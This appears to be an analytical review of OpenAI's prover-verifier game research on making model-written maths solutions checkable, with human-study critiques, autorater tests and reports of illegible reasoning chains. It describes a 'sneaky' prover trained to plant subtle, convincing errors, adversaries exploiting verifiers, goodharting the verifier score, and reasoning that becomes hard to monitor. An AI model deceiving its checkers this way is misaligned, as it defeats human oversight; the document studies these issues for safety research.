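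When the verifier can check an answer without an explanation and scores only that answer, the game has an equilibrium in which the prover gives the correct answer and explains nothing. Writing gibberish before the correct answer would produce the same utilities, because they depend on the text only through its final answer and the verifier's score.

The theorem also allows better equilibria. Kim and Lee point out that the verifier can have zero loss without being a perfect classifier, because it can give low scores to correct solutions that the helpful prover never writes. For example, if the verifier accepted only solutions that set out each step, the helpful prover would have to write them that way. But the theorem doesn't favour this equilibrium over the one with bare answers, so any pressure towards readable text has to come from the verifier's weakness.

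Kirchner and colleagues assume elsewhere that the verifier cannot produce solutions without the prover's help, but the theorem does not require this. Adding the condition would raise the question of whether such a weak verifier has any strategy with zero loss. Anil and colleagues deal with this by limiting the verifier to a given set of strategies and assuming that at least one of them is complete and sound. Hammond and Adam-Day include the weakness in their definition of the game, which requires that a verifier do far worse than the best possible result when its provers send random messages. In OpenAI's experiment, the verifier is weak because it is a small model. Whether a small model needs the same kind of explanation as a person is an empirical question.

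The theorem also describes an exact equilibrium, but training is always approximate. The verifier's utility is an average over problems, so its loss can be small even if it fails completely on a few of them. For example, a verifier that is perfect on 999 problems out of 1,000 but accepts any solution to the last one has a tiny average loss, yet a sneaky prover can fool it on that problem every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore separate average loss from worst-case loss, and in their experiments they count the cases that a verifier misjudges in all ten attempts. Anil and colleagues warn that researchers know little about how provers and verifiers behave near an equilibrium but not at one.

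### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to a standard set of grade-school maths problems, so that a shortage would not limit training. They randomly split the problems into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. The split prevents the verifier from memorizing the answers to the problems on which it will score the prover. Memorizing them would make it more like the verifier with an answer key.

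Each round starts by training the verifier on solutions to its own half of the problems. A program labels each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the recorded one. In round 0, the solutions all come from the prover as it was before the game, including its natural mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds replace some of these. Each source contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the number per problem stays the same.

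In the theory, the verifier's score lies between 0 and 1. In the experiment it can be any number, which the paper writes as V(x, z), and the verifier learns from comparisons. For a correct solution z⁺ and an incorrect solution z⁻ to the same problem, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The loss is 0.69 when the two solutions have equal scores, 0.05 when the correct one is 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it is 3 points behind. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a problem would not change it. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred near zero. Kirchner and colleagues report that scoring solutions one at a time, as in the theory, produced similar overall behaviour, and that they chose comparisons for engineering convenience.

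The prover then trains by reinforcement learning on its own half of the problems. For each problem, the program assigns it the helpful or sneaky role with equal probability. The roles differ only in the prompt. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed explanation that a student would understand. The sneaky prompt adds that a "dishonest mode" is active and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, which it presents as a study aid. It also warns that the model will receive negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

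When the next round begins, both models return to their starting weights, and only the collection of solutions carries over. A verifier in round 4 has therefore trained for as long as the verifier in round 0, but on more varied mistakes. This makes the rounds easy to compare, because any difference between them must come from the data or from chance.

The collection also keeps the sneaky prover from reusing old exploits, such as one from two rounds ago, because it includes solutions from all the earlier rounds. As OpenAI explains, the prover has to find a new exploit in every round.

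This procedure differs from the game because a Stackelberg leader anticipates the follower's best response, whereas this verifier learns only from the responses of earlier provers. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium with neural networks, and describe their goal as an approximate local equilibrium.

### Scoring four solutions

The choice of reward for the prover turned out to matter a good deal. The version that worked best is the signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the program subtracts the batch's average score from each score to give a relative score, V′. The reward is then:

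- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution suits the role

Suppose a batch contains four solutions with verifier scores of 2, 1, −0.5 and −2.5, and only the solutions that scored 2 and −0.5 are correct. The scores average zero, so the relative scores equal the original scores. In training, each role has its own batch, but applying both roles' rules to the same four solutions makes the rules easier to compare. The table also includes two alternative rewards that Kirchner and colleagues tested.

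| Solution | Verifier score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B, incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| D, incorrect | −2.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Under the SRC reward, the helpful prover loses a point for solution C, which is correct, because the verifier scored it as less convincing than average. It loses the same amount for solution B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. If B had scored only 0.4 above average, the prover would have lost just 0.4, so the wrong solution would have earned more than the correct one. This breaks the theorem's first condition on rewards, which requires solutions that suit the prover's role to always earn more than those that don't. Kirchner and colleagues broke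 it deliberately, to give convincingness priority over correctness.

The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward does the opposite. A solution that suits the prover's role gets its verifier score as the reward, and any other solution gets a fixed penalty of −2, which Kirchner and colleagues set below practically all verifier scores. The helpful prover now gets a higher reward for solution C than for either wrong solution. (The penalty has to be this low because the sneaky prover gets more reward for a correct solution than for any wrong solution that scores below the penalty, as solution D does at −2.5.) CGC is closer to the theory than SRC, but it worked less well. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

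This is probably because the verifier learned to recognize the prover's role instead of the mistakes in its solutions. With the CGC reward, the sneaky prover quickly became inaccurate, and its solutions became convincing more slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles settled early into distinct styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are not, so a verifier can do well on its training data by telling the styles apart, without checking any arithmetic. The next sneaky prover can then fool it by changing style.

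To test how distinct the roles were, they trained a very small model to guess whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. They measured its success by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the SRC reward, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the CGC reward, the roles remained easy to separate throughout training.

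This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison involves only two rewards and Kirchner and colleagues say they may not have tuned the CGC version well. It also suggests why the flat penalty in SRC might help. In either role, the prover earns a positive reward only by writing something more convincing than the rest of the batch, so both roles have an incentive to move towards whatever style the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover gains less from being wrong in a way that no verifier would accept.

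The third reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles or reference to correctness. This resembles ordinary RLHF, with the verifier in place of a reward model. Kirchner and colleagues call it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were right, which means it had found solutions that scored well for reasons other than correctness. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data.

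Over successive rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach this point, so a verifier can become more robust without a dedicated sneaky prover. But the gains did not always extend to other kinds of attack. In a small pilot study with design flaws, people were no better at judging solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that the score-only reward improves soundness to some extent, but that they lack evidence that it makes text more legible to people.

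### Attacks on the trained verifier

In the main experiment with the SRC reward, both roles became steadily more convincing within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of a round, then dipped near the end, perhaps because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. In each successive round, the sneaky prover needed more steps to become almost always wrong. This could be because the verifier was becoming harder to fool, or because the shared weights meant that training in the helpful role held the sneaky role back.

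Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate adversaries that had no helpful role. They used all three rewards and ran the attacks against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. With the SRC and CGC rewards, they counted an attack as successful once 95 percent of the adversary's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the score-only reward, an attack succeeded once the adversary's accuracy fell below 20 percent.

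The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, the SRC and score-only adversaries could exploit it until round 4. The CGC attack is perhaps the most informative of the three because these verifiers had never trained against provers with that reward.

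These results show that the verifier became harder to fool, but not that fooling it became impossible. Every adversary started from the same model and searched by reinforcement learning for a limited number of steps. Someone with access to the verifier's weights could search for a misleading text directly, as Anil and colleagues did in their stress test. Kirchner and colleagues list such attacks among those a fuller evaluation would include.

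A second test used solutions from the helpful prover alone. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues collected n solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the verifier's highest-scored solution was correct. A verifier that scored at random would succeed half the time. The test gets harder as n grows, because a single incorrect solution with an inflated score can make the verifier fail. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem and found that accuracy on this test increased over the rounds.

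The equal split matters because the helpful prover also got better at maths over the rounds. Without the split, the verifier would have looked better just because it had fewer wrong solutions to choose from. But the test pairs each round's verifier with the same round's prover, so it can't show whether the verifier got better at judging solutions or the solutions got easier to judge. This may not matter for checkability, which is a property of the prover and verifier together. The test also leaves out problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves.

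The mistakes that still fooled the verifier changed as well. One solution from round 0 was to a problem in which John spent three hours on three exams. The first took 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third took 45. The sneaky prover wrote that 45 + 90 is 110, that three hours is 150 minutes, and that 150 − 110 is 33. Early in round 1, another solution that scored well, to a problem about a lemonade stall, included several paragraphs on the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's possible motives.

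By round 3, the sneaky prover could be much more careful. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons and $100 each. Every other step follows correctly. Not all the later solutions were so subtle (one from the same round gives November 11 days), but the overall trend was the same when GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution stayed very poor, while the average portion improved.

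A robust verifier does not directly protect people who use the prover later. Zhang and colleagues observe that prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training. They contrast these games with self-proving models, in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier queries the model about each answer. In OpenAI's method, the verifier can be dropped after training, and anyone reading a solution then depends on behavior the prover learned while the verifier was scoring it.

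The prover also learns to write deceptive solutions, because the helpful and deceptive roles share one set of weights. A different prompt is enough to make it produce them. Hammond and Adam-Day raise the general concern that a model that learns to mislead weaker models through prover-verifier training may also become better at manipulating people.

### How weak the verifier should be

If the pressure towards readable text comes from the verifier's weakness, the verifier's size should matter. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. With verifiers that had between a thousandth and about one sixty-third of the prover's compute, the results were similar, in that the helpful prover improved and the sneaky prover became less able to produce wrong but convincing answers. The method didn't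 work with verifiers outside that range.

With a verifier at 10⁻⁴, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with a long series of promises to introduce useful concepts, notations and naming conventions. It then switches from ages to dollars, gives 3 × 5 as 190, and ends with the answer 385. A verifier this small apparently rewarded text that sounded like an explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier whose abilities are too limited may be fundamentally unable to verify anything.

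When the prover and verifier were the same size, the prover became good at solving the problems, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that is very similar to it, and so can keep finding new ones to exploit.

The example of the verifier with an answer key suggests that the poor legibility may have another cause. A verifier as capable as the prover can solve many grade-school problems itself, so it can often judge a solution by its final answer and needs the steps less. This would explain why the solutions were accurate but hard to read, though not why the verifier stopped becoming more robust, so both factors may have contributed.

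Other experiments give some support to using a verifier of intermediate size. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers of different sizes to decide whether two networks of points and lines had the same structure, and let them question a prover. The prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could learn to solve it with help. The smallest verifiers failed even with a prover, and the largest needed one less. Kim and Lee ran their version of the game with much smaller open models, and a seven-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the solutions became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but a preliminary trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier showed little improvement. Kim and Lee judged the solutions by reading samples and did not test them with human evaluators.

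The exact limits of the range are uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the smallest and largest verifiers failed because of poor hyperparameters (the settings that control training). They mainly tuned the share of the verifier's training data that comes from each earlier round. They chose the value that made robustness increase over the rounds for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used that value for every other size. This gave the method an advantage at the size where it worked well, and better tuning might extend the range in either direction. The range may also depend on the difficulty of the problems, since a verifier that is too small to follow a long proof may be large enough for simple arithmetic word problems.

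## Whether text that a model can check is text that people can check

The models in OpenAI's game get no information about which solutions people find clear. If the game produces text that people can check, it is because a small model and a human reader need similar things from a solution, such as explicit steps and clearly named quantities. Kirchner and colleagues report being surprised that legibility to small models seemed to transfer to people. Their evidence for this transfer hypothesis comes from one large human study and an earlier, flawed pilot.

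### The main study

The main study used solutions to test-set problems from the same grade-school maths collection. The solutions came from the starting model, a model trained only on correctness for 3,000 or 7,000 steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each model and problem, the researchers kept up to one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they dropped about a third of the problems because the 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

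They randomly assigned the solutions to 75 contractors, so that each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model. Guessing would have been right about half the time, and the researchers excluded four contractors who did not do significantly better than that. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments, or a little over 200 per person. Nobody worked for more than four hours, a limit meant to prevent learning and fatigue. Contractors earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and received no feedback on their accuracy.

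The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The instructions told them that they might not have time to read everything and should guess if time ran out. In the sample task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh 50 pounds. The frog weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The contractor has to judge a solution that calculates the total weight of the five animals and their 20-pound container.

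The solution contains the phrase "the pink frog is a green toad", which should be that they weigh the same, and it adds up the weights in one long chain of equations. But every weight and the total of 260 pounds are right, so the correct verdict is "true". Together, the problem and solution are more than 200 words long, which many adults would struggle to read carefully in 45 seconds, let alone check.

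### What the contractors could judge

Kirchner and colleagues published the contractors' accuracy and speed only as graphs, without the values, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size. Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI stated that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so if people did no worse than guessing on the highly optimized solutions, they misjudged at most about a quarter of the less optimized ones.

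Over the rounds of the game, contractors became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and needed less time to reach correct verdicts. By the end, these solutions were about as legible as the starting model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems. Since the contractors' accuracy rose to this level, the early rounds had apparently made the solutions harder to check than the starting model's.

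The study therefore found that the game preserved legibility while the model's accuracy rose. It did not find that the final solutions were clearer than those from before training. The claim in the paper's title that the game "improves" legibility is true of later rounds compared with earlier ones, and of the final helpful prover compared with the correctness-only model.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish accepting incorrect solutions from rejecting correct ones, a difference that matters for oversight. Suppose half the solutions are correct. A contractor who accepts every correct solution and half of the incorrect ones is right 75 percent of the time, and so is one who rejects every incorrect solution and half of the correct ones, but only the first lets mistakes through. The paper reports average accuracy, so it is unclear whether the helpful prover's later solutions made people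 better at catching mistakes or mainly more willing to accept right answers.

Some of the contractors' extra errors on the correctness-only model's solutions may also be defensible. The scoring depended only on the final answer, so marking a barely intelligible solution as false would have counted as an error if the solution ended in the right number.

Dropping problems on which all of a model's samples were correct may also have affected the comparison. As a model improves, the easiest problems drop out, so its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where people may also find mistakes harder to spot. The correctness-only model was the most accurate, so harder problems could explain part of the contractors' trouble with it. But the helpful prover also solved more problems in later rounds, which should have made its solutions harder to judge, and people judged them better.

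The incorrect solutions in the main study contained ordinary errors and were not written to deceive. The study can therefore show whether people accept good solutions and notice ordinary errors, but not whether they can resist deceptive solutions. Soundness is about deception, and the only human evidence on that comes from the pilot.

### The pilot

In the pilot, ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. The solutions came from the sneaky prover and from the models trained only on the verifier's score. The contractors labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but this share fell over the rounds. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports this decline alongside the main study's result, but the caveat that it comes from a potentially flawed pilot appears only in the body.

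The problem was that contractors judged all the solutions from round 0 first, then those from round 1, and so on over a month. By the later rounds, they had had more practice and more time to get tired of the task. If they were tired of it, their accuracy could have fallen even if the sneaky solutions had become no subtler. If they had learned from practice, the true decline would be larger than the measured one. The pilot's results are consistent with both possibilities.

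Two other results have the same flaw. People were no better at judging solutions from later rounds of the score-only training, but fatigue could have hidden a real improvement. The graph of people's accuracy on solutions from the prover trained with an equally large verifier also comes from the pilot, so the claim that a large verifier leads to illegible text is supported mainly by sample solutions.

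GPT-4's ratings suggest that the sneaky prover's mistakes became more localized, so people may well have found them harder to spot. Kirchner and colleagues treat the decline as evidence of transfer, since the solutions that were harder for the small verifier to catch were also harder for people. But if the pilot result holds, the decline is bad news for human oversight, because people became easier to fool over the same rounds in which the verifier improved. The verifier trains on each round's deceptive solutions before it faces the next, and people have no such practice.

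Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to plant subtle mistakes in solutions. These flawed solutions could then be used to train critique models that point out errors to human readers. However, those readers would be relying on the critique model's help, not on the legibility of the solution.

### Whether the verifier made the difference

Even if the main study's results are accurate, they could have a cause other than the verifier's need for checkable text. The helpful prover may have stayed legible because its style stayed close to that of the starting model, which was already legible. The starting model had learned from mathematical derivations written by people, and training subtracted a small penalty from the prover's reward when its output drifted from the starting model's.

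The correctness-only model is a good test of this explanation because it had the same starting point and penalty. Its solutions still became largely unintelligible, so the penalty alone was not enough to preserve legibility.

But the correctness-only model may also have changed more because it was trained harder. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved only about half of its improvement in accuracy. An earlier version of the correctness-only model, one only as accurate as the helpful prover, might have been just as legible. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped its training when it was less accurate but more legible, and say they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. For a comparison, however, they could have chosen the point at which the two models were equally accurate.

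Comparing the rounds gives the best reply to this objection, since only the verifier's training data changes from one to the next. The researchers stopped each round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, which took more steps each time. Legibility rose over the rounds, though it should have fallen if it depended only on how little the prover had trained. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the verifier itself mattered.

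The human study still covers only a single run, with one sequence of rounds, one size of verifier and one reward. The 15,983 judgments make the measurements of that run's solutions more precise, but they cannot show whether a second run would produce the same trend. Kirchner and colleagues repeated other parts of the experiment with different verifiers and rewards, but apart from the pilot they did not have people judge the results.

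Another possible cause is length. The correctness-only model wrote long solutions, and a reader with 45 seconds will do worse on those even if every sentence is clear. Perhaps the verifier only discouraged rambling, in which case a simple penalty on length might have worked as well. OpenAI's sample solutions to the problem about Shawna's father are some evidence against this, because the solution from round 5 is much longer than the starting model's. But this is only one problem, and the study did not measure the effect of length separately.

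The prompts might also have contributed. The helpful prover was prompted to give a detailed explanation, whereas the starting model continued from two worked examples. A good prompt can make a model's writing clearer without any training. The difference in prompts cannot explain the improvement over the rounds, since the helpful prover's prompt stayed the same, but it makes comparisons between the helpful prover and the starting model harder to interpret.

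### From preserved legibility to replacing raters

Even if the verifier did preserve legibility, it might not do so as well as human raters would. The experiment doesn't show how much legibility someone would lose if they stopped paying raters, because no model in it was trained on human ratings of clarity. The correctness-only model had no feedback on its reasoning at all, so beating it shows only that a verifier is better than no feedback. Kirchner and colleagues are careful to describe their approach as complementary to human feedback. OpenAI's claim that the method reduces reliance on human judgments is also true in the sense that the researchers did not collect any such ratings for training.

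The best argument for using a verifier is that human raters do not set a very good standard, because they tend to favour confident, fluent text. Training on correct and incorrect solutions encourages a verifier to ignore fluency when it does not correlate with correctness. A model trained on human clarity ratings might therefore write solutions that people enjoy more but judge less accurately than those of a model trained with a verifier. This prediction is plausible, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test it.

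The starting model had already learned from human demonstrations what a clear derivation looks like, so the verifier may have helped to maintain a human style without being able to produce one. Repeating the training on models without maths-specific preparation does not settle this, because contractors judged only solutions from the main run. Even the models without that preparation were presumably pretrained on a lot of human-written mathematics. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a field where models have few human examples to imitate.

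The time limit and the easy problems also make the study unlike expert review. Most of the contractors could probably have solved the problems themselves in a few minutes. The 45-second limit was meant to put them at a disadvantage similar to that of a person checking a more capable model.

A time limit makes sense because reviewers are often in a hurry, and because with unlimited time nearly everyone would judge grade-school solutions correctly, which would hide differences in legibility. But people who lack time and people who lack knowledge need different kinds of help. Someone in a hurry benefits from short solutions with one calculation per line. An expert who spends a week on a difficult proof may not care about the layout, but may need an explanation of why an unfamiliar construction works. There is no obvious reason why a small verifier trained on arithmetic would reward such an explanation.

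Kirchner and colleagues describe their dataset as relatively easy, with fairly standardized solutions, and call for more extensive human studies. They also point out that some judgments are hard to justify in words. Most people can recognize a friend's face, for example, but could not write an explanation that lets a stranger verify it.

### How people read other reasoning text

A limited search found no replication of the 2024 human study, and no other test of whether people can check text from a model trained against a machine verifier. In 2026, Kim and Lee trained models with their own version of the game without human evaluators, and they list a human study as future work. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the 2024 study for the finding that this kind of training helps people check solutions under time pressure.

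Researchers have, however, studied how people read reasoning from models that were not trained to make it checkable. These studies test the more general idea that text suited to a model will also suit a person, but they cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's result.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives a fuller account of the questionnaire study in which people found raw DeepSeek-R1 reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it. Each participant read five examples of one kind of text and rated its clarity and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how mentally demanding the task was. The scores for mental demand were 4.65 for the raw reasoning, 2.87 for the summaries, and 2.31 for short texts that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. The table labels these numbers as medians, but they look more like means.

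The raw reasoning was still usually the best training material, and Bhambri and colleagues found that even wrong reasoning could be useful. They trained two small models on reasoning that was deliberately wrong but ended in the right answer. The questions asked, for instance, which employer someone had worked for while also working at a certain university. The wrong reasoning named the wrong type of relation between the dates and cited an irrelevant fact. One model answered 63.9 percent of these questions correctly after training on the wrong reasoning and 52.9 percent after training on correct reasoning. The other model also did better with the wrong reasoning, but on a second set of questions, both did better with correct reasoning.

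Models can benefit from text that people find exhausting, and sometimes from text that makes no sense. This weakens the case for assuming that a model's preferences match a person's, but a verifier uses text differently. The models that benefited learned to imitate reasoning that always came with a correct answer, so they didn't need to use its content. A verifier has to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the incorrect ones imitate the correct ones well enough, it must use the content to do so. The experiments by Bhambri and colleagues are therefore a better argument against measuring clarity by a model's training gains than against OpenAI's method.

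Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people understand how one step in a model's reasoning influences another. They used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, Qwen-3, on 15 problems from the same grade-school collection that OpenAI used. They deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

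Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target sentence, and showed what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. Participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Neither their education nor their experience with AI made a consistent difference. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40 percent of the time.

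In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote that it should perhaps find something else first. Another earlier sentence also gives the length as 60 metres and looks like the obvious choice, but when the researchers deleted that one, the model still wrote the target sentence.

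These results matter for using a chain of thought to learn how a model works, but much less for checking its solution. A reader can multiply 3 by 3 by 60 and confirm that James runs 540 metres a week without knowing why the model wrote any particular sentence. The test also concerns only the next sentence, and deleting a remark about working step by step might change the order in which the model mentions the facts without affecting its solution. Levy and colleagues therefore provide little evidence against the transfer hypothesis, but good evidence that people can misunderstand how a model produced a solution that they can check.

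### A comparison that could settle the matter

To find out whether a verifier can replace human raters, researchers would have to train models with each and have people check the results. They would train one group of models only on correctness, a second on correctness with a penalty for length, a third on correctness and human clarity ratings, and a fourth through the game with a verifier. Every run would start from the same model and use the same prompt, and each group would include several runs to reduce the effect of chance. The researchers would then compare versions that were equally accurate.

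People would then judge solutions to the same problems from every group, in random order. These would include correct solutions, honest mistakes, and incorrect solutions by models trained to deceive the kind of judge used in their group. The researchers would report separately how often people accepted incorrect solutions and how often they rejected correct ones. Some participants would be laypeople with a short time limit, and others would be experts with plenty of time, judging solutions to problems they could not easily solve themselves.

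The human test need not be larger than the one in 2024. By a standard calculation, detecting an increase from 20 to 25 percent in the share of incorrect solutions that people accept would take about 1,100 judgments in each group being compared, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. Collecting that many for each type of solution (correct solutions, honest mistakes and deliberate deceptions) in all four groups would take about 13,000 judgments, compared with the 15,983 that Kirchner and colleagues collected. The real number would be higher because judgments by the same person or of the same solution are not independent, and testing experts separately would add to it. The clarity ratings for the third group would be a further expense.

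If people accepted no more incorrect solutions from the verifier group than from the human-rated group, and rejected no more correct ones, developers would have a good case for replacing the raters on problems of that kind. If the verifier group did well with hurried laypeople but not with experts, that case would hold only for quick checks of easy work. If a length penalty did just as well, developers could get the same legibility without training a verifier.

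## Language models as raters of clarity

In 2024, OpenAI used 75 contractors to test whether its trained prover's solutions were still legible. Repeating the test on every new model would mean recruiting people each time. Researchers have since proposed cheaper tests of clarity, in which a language model replaces the human readers. These models rate the text after training and do not supply the reward during it. If they worked well enough, they could replace the contractors, the only group of people the OpenAI experiment required.

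### A rubric and a capable model

An autorater is a language model that follows a written rubric to give the score a human rater would otherwise give. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply their 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage. They published the full prompt so that developers can run it on any capable model, and they recommend running it before each release. A falling score would be a sign that some change in training had made the model's reasoning harder to read.

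They use only hard problems because a model may solve an easy one without needing to write anything down. Its chain of thought could then be a rationalization unrelated to how it found the answer.

The researchers calibrated the autorater on a single chemistry problem, balancing a redox reaction. They started with a chain of thought that a person had judged perfect for both legibility and coverage, then made it worse by hand. To reduce legibility, they made the wording increasingly flowery, then nonsensical, and finally replaced it with random characters. To reduce coverage, they deleted more and more of the derivation until little was left except a statement of intent to solve the problem. The autorater's scores eventually matched the ones they expected. But they had used these same cases to improve the prompt, so the match shows only that a prompt can be made to fit their judgments on one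 problem.

A larger check used reasoning about expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. Programs and models damaged the text, for example by encoding it in Base64, rewriting it in a fictional language, swapping words for random ones while keeping the grammar, or changing language every few words. These changes lowered legibility scores from nearly 100 percent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 percent. Removing paragraphs or the most important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high, as it should.

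Most of this damage is crude and, as with Base64, easy to notice without an autorater. A more useful test would be whether the autorater can distinguish a clear argument from a slightly confusing one. Emmons and colleagues would have needed human readers to say which was which, and they did not use a panel of readers in either check.

They then scored correct answers from five models. The table gives the scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

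| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

Pro gave no chain of thought a legibility score below 2. The main criticisms were that the reasoning was repetitive or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between models mostly negligible and see no substantial difference between the two raters.

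That is true of the ranking, but less so of Qwen3's score. If every imperfect chain of thought lost exactly one point, about 11 in 100 of Qwen3's would be imperfect by Pro's ratings and about 26 in 100 by Flash's. With scores so close to the maximum, small differences between raters can be as large as the differences between models. The autorater may detect a sudden loss of legibility, but it is little help in judging which of two good models writes more clearly.

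Gemini uses the rubric to rate whether a typical person could follow the text without help, but it is one of the most capable models of its time. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps the model being rated can skip without losing marks for coverage. If Gemini fills in a missing step without detecting the gap, it will give full marks to reasoning that a person could not follow.

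### Gibberish and a faulty host

The autorater found almost no gibberish in real reasoning, but another grader had found a lot. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models GPQA Diamond questions without the answer choices and used GPT-4o to grade how illegible their reasoning was. A grade of 1 means the text is clear, 3 means some of it is condensed, and anything above 5 means it becomes difficult to monitor. Ten of the models were reasoning models, which write at length before answering. All of these except Anthropic's six Claude models sometimes produced illegible reasoning, then returned to normal prose for the answer.

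One question was how many organic products form when a certain bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. DeepSeek-R1 started sensibly, but partway through it referred to "benz Sibelius", apparently meaning the intermediate benzyne. Near the end, it wrote unrelated words with a few chemical terms scattered among them.

Jose also tested whether a model needs its illegible text to answer correctly. When the reasoning of QwQ, another open model, became illegible, Jose cut it off and made the model answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36 percent. The illegible text may have helped QwQ answer correctly, but the cut also removed any later reasoning that was legible. When QwQ attempted each question 100 times, the legibility of an attempt was almost uncorrelated with its correctness (0.06 on average).

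The result for DeepSeek-R1 did not replicate. The model's weights are public, so many companies host copies of it. Jose used one hosted by Targon. Another researcher later ran the same code with a copy hosted by Novita, using the same grader and again sampling three answers to each of 100 questions.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Hosted by Targon | Hosted by Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility grade | 4.30 | 2.28 |
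| Graded 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. The Novita copy also answered better, so the Targon copy was probably faulty. Forty-two of the 60 Targon responses that GPT-4o had graded 7 or higher ended in a wrong answer. DeepSeek itself no longer offered the model, so there was no official copy to compare them with.

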